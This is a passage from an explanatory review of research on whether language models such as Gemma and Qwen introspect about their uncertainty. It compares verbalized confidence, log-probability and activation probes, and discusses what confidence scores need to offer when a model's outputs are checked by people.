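| Words and lengths of question and answer | 0.56 | – |

Among wrong answers, log-probability did not predict which ones Gemma would reject, but Gemma's verbalized confidence did so fairly well. The same pattern appeared in Qwen2.5-7B. Kumaran and colleagues take this pattern as evidence of a second-order process. At the least, the model's verbalized confidence and its decision to reject an answer share information that the answer's log-probability doesn't contain.

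That shared information didn't make the confidence ratings better than log-probability at predicting whether Gemma's first answer was right. The ratings had an AUROC of 0.74, compared with 0.76 for log-probability. A signal can determine what a model accepts or rejects without predicting correctness well, as the experiments on abstention also suggest.

The last row of the table is a control for surface features. It uses 100 word features from the questions, 100 from the answers, and the length of each. Its AUROC of 0.56 is close to chance, so simple wording can't explain the probe's success. But the control is a weak stand-in for an outside observer, because 200 word features can't identify most obscure names or check a fact. Another capable language model might predict Gemma's verdicts much better.

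Another experiment suggests that the second process is answer checking. The researchers replaced Gemma's answers with wrong ones written by GPT-4o and labelled them as a candidate's answers. Gemma was better at rejecting these than its own errors. Its d′, a measure of sensitivity where 0 is chance, was 1.67 for its own answers, 2.57 with plausible substitutes and 5.08 with unrelated ones. The comparison is uneven because Gemma's own errors are wrong answers it was already inclined to give. Still, the process works on answers that Gemma didn't produce. Its result can differ from Gemma's recall, but it evaluates the answer, whereas the strong view requires it to represent the recall.

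One result might show that the activations carry information about the model and not just about the answer. When Gemma changed a wrong answer, neither its confidence rating nor its verdict predicted whether the new answer would be right, but the probe did, with an AUROC of 0.61 (0.77 in Qwen). Kumaran and colleagues infer that the activations encode whether the model has the knowledge to correct itself. Gemma's success rate over 20 attempts at each question didn't account for the result. However, the surface features alone predicted the correctness of second answers with an AUROC of 0.585, so the probe's advantage in Gemma may be very small.

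Gemma had no confidence training in any of these experiments. Training could add a readout like the formula above without creating a monitor. For a similar reason, Singh and colleagues leave out models fine-tuned to detect injections, since training may build a mechanism for that one task instead of revealing a general ability. A good trained confidence score is therefore particularly weak evidence of introspection in the strong sense.

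### What the choice of definition changes

Suppose an archive uses a model to date treaties and sends every date with a score below 50% to a historian. The archive needs the score to be low when the model is likely to get the date wrong, including for kinds of treaty absent from the confidence training. The historian checks the same dates whether or not the model also represents its own ignorance.

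The archive therefore needs scores that are introspective in the weak sense, even under distribution shift. A causal link on familiar questions isn't enough, because a score might depend on recall for treaties like those in training but on the signatories' fame for other treaties. Researchers can test for this by changing what the model knows while keeping the text the same, and by asking questions on which the old cues mislead.

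Even introspection in the strong sense wouldn't guarantee a useful confidence score. Opus 4.1 may have detected injected concepts through a genuine monitor, but it missed about four in five of them. A confidence score that flagged only about one in five errors would leave users to find the rest.

The claim that a model is aware of its own uncertainty requires introspection in the strong sense, which neither calibration nor a high AUROC can establish. Singh and colleagues offer no direct test for it, partly because philosophers disagree about what makes one state a representation of another. They suggest finding cases where first-order and second-order accounts predict different reports, then tracing the mechanism inside the model.

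Their comparison with reflective programs suggests testing whether a model can put the same information to new uses. A model that represented "I am guessing here" should be able to state a low number, choose the easier of two questions and explain that it guessed, even if it was trained on only one of these tasks. When researchers trained GPT-4.1-mini either to state its confidence or to choose between questions, neither skill reliably improved the other. Separate readouts would produce that result. Transfer between the skills would have made a monitor more plausible but would not have established one, because several readouts could draw on the same signal of how strongly the model recalled the answer.
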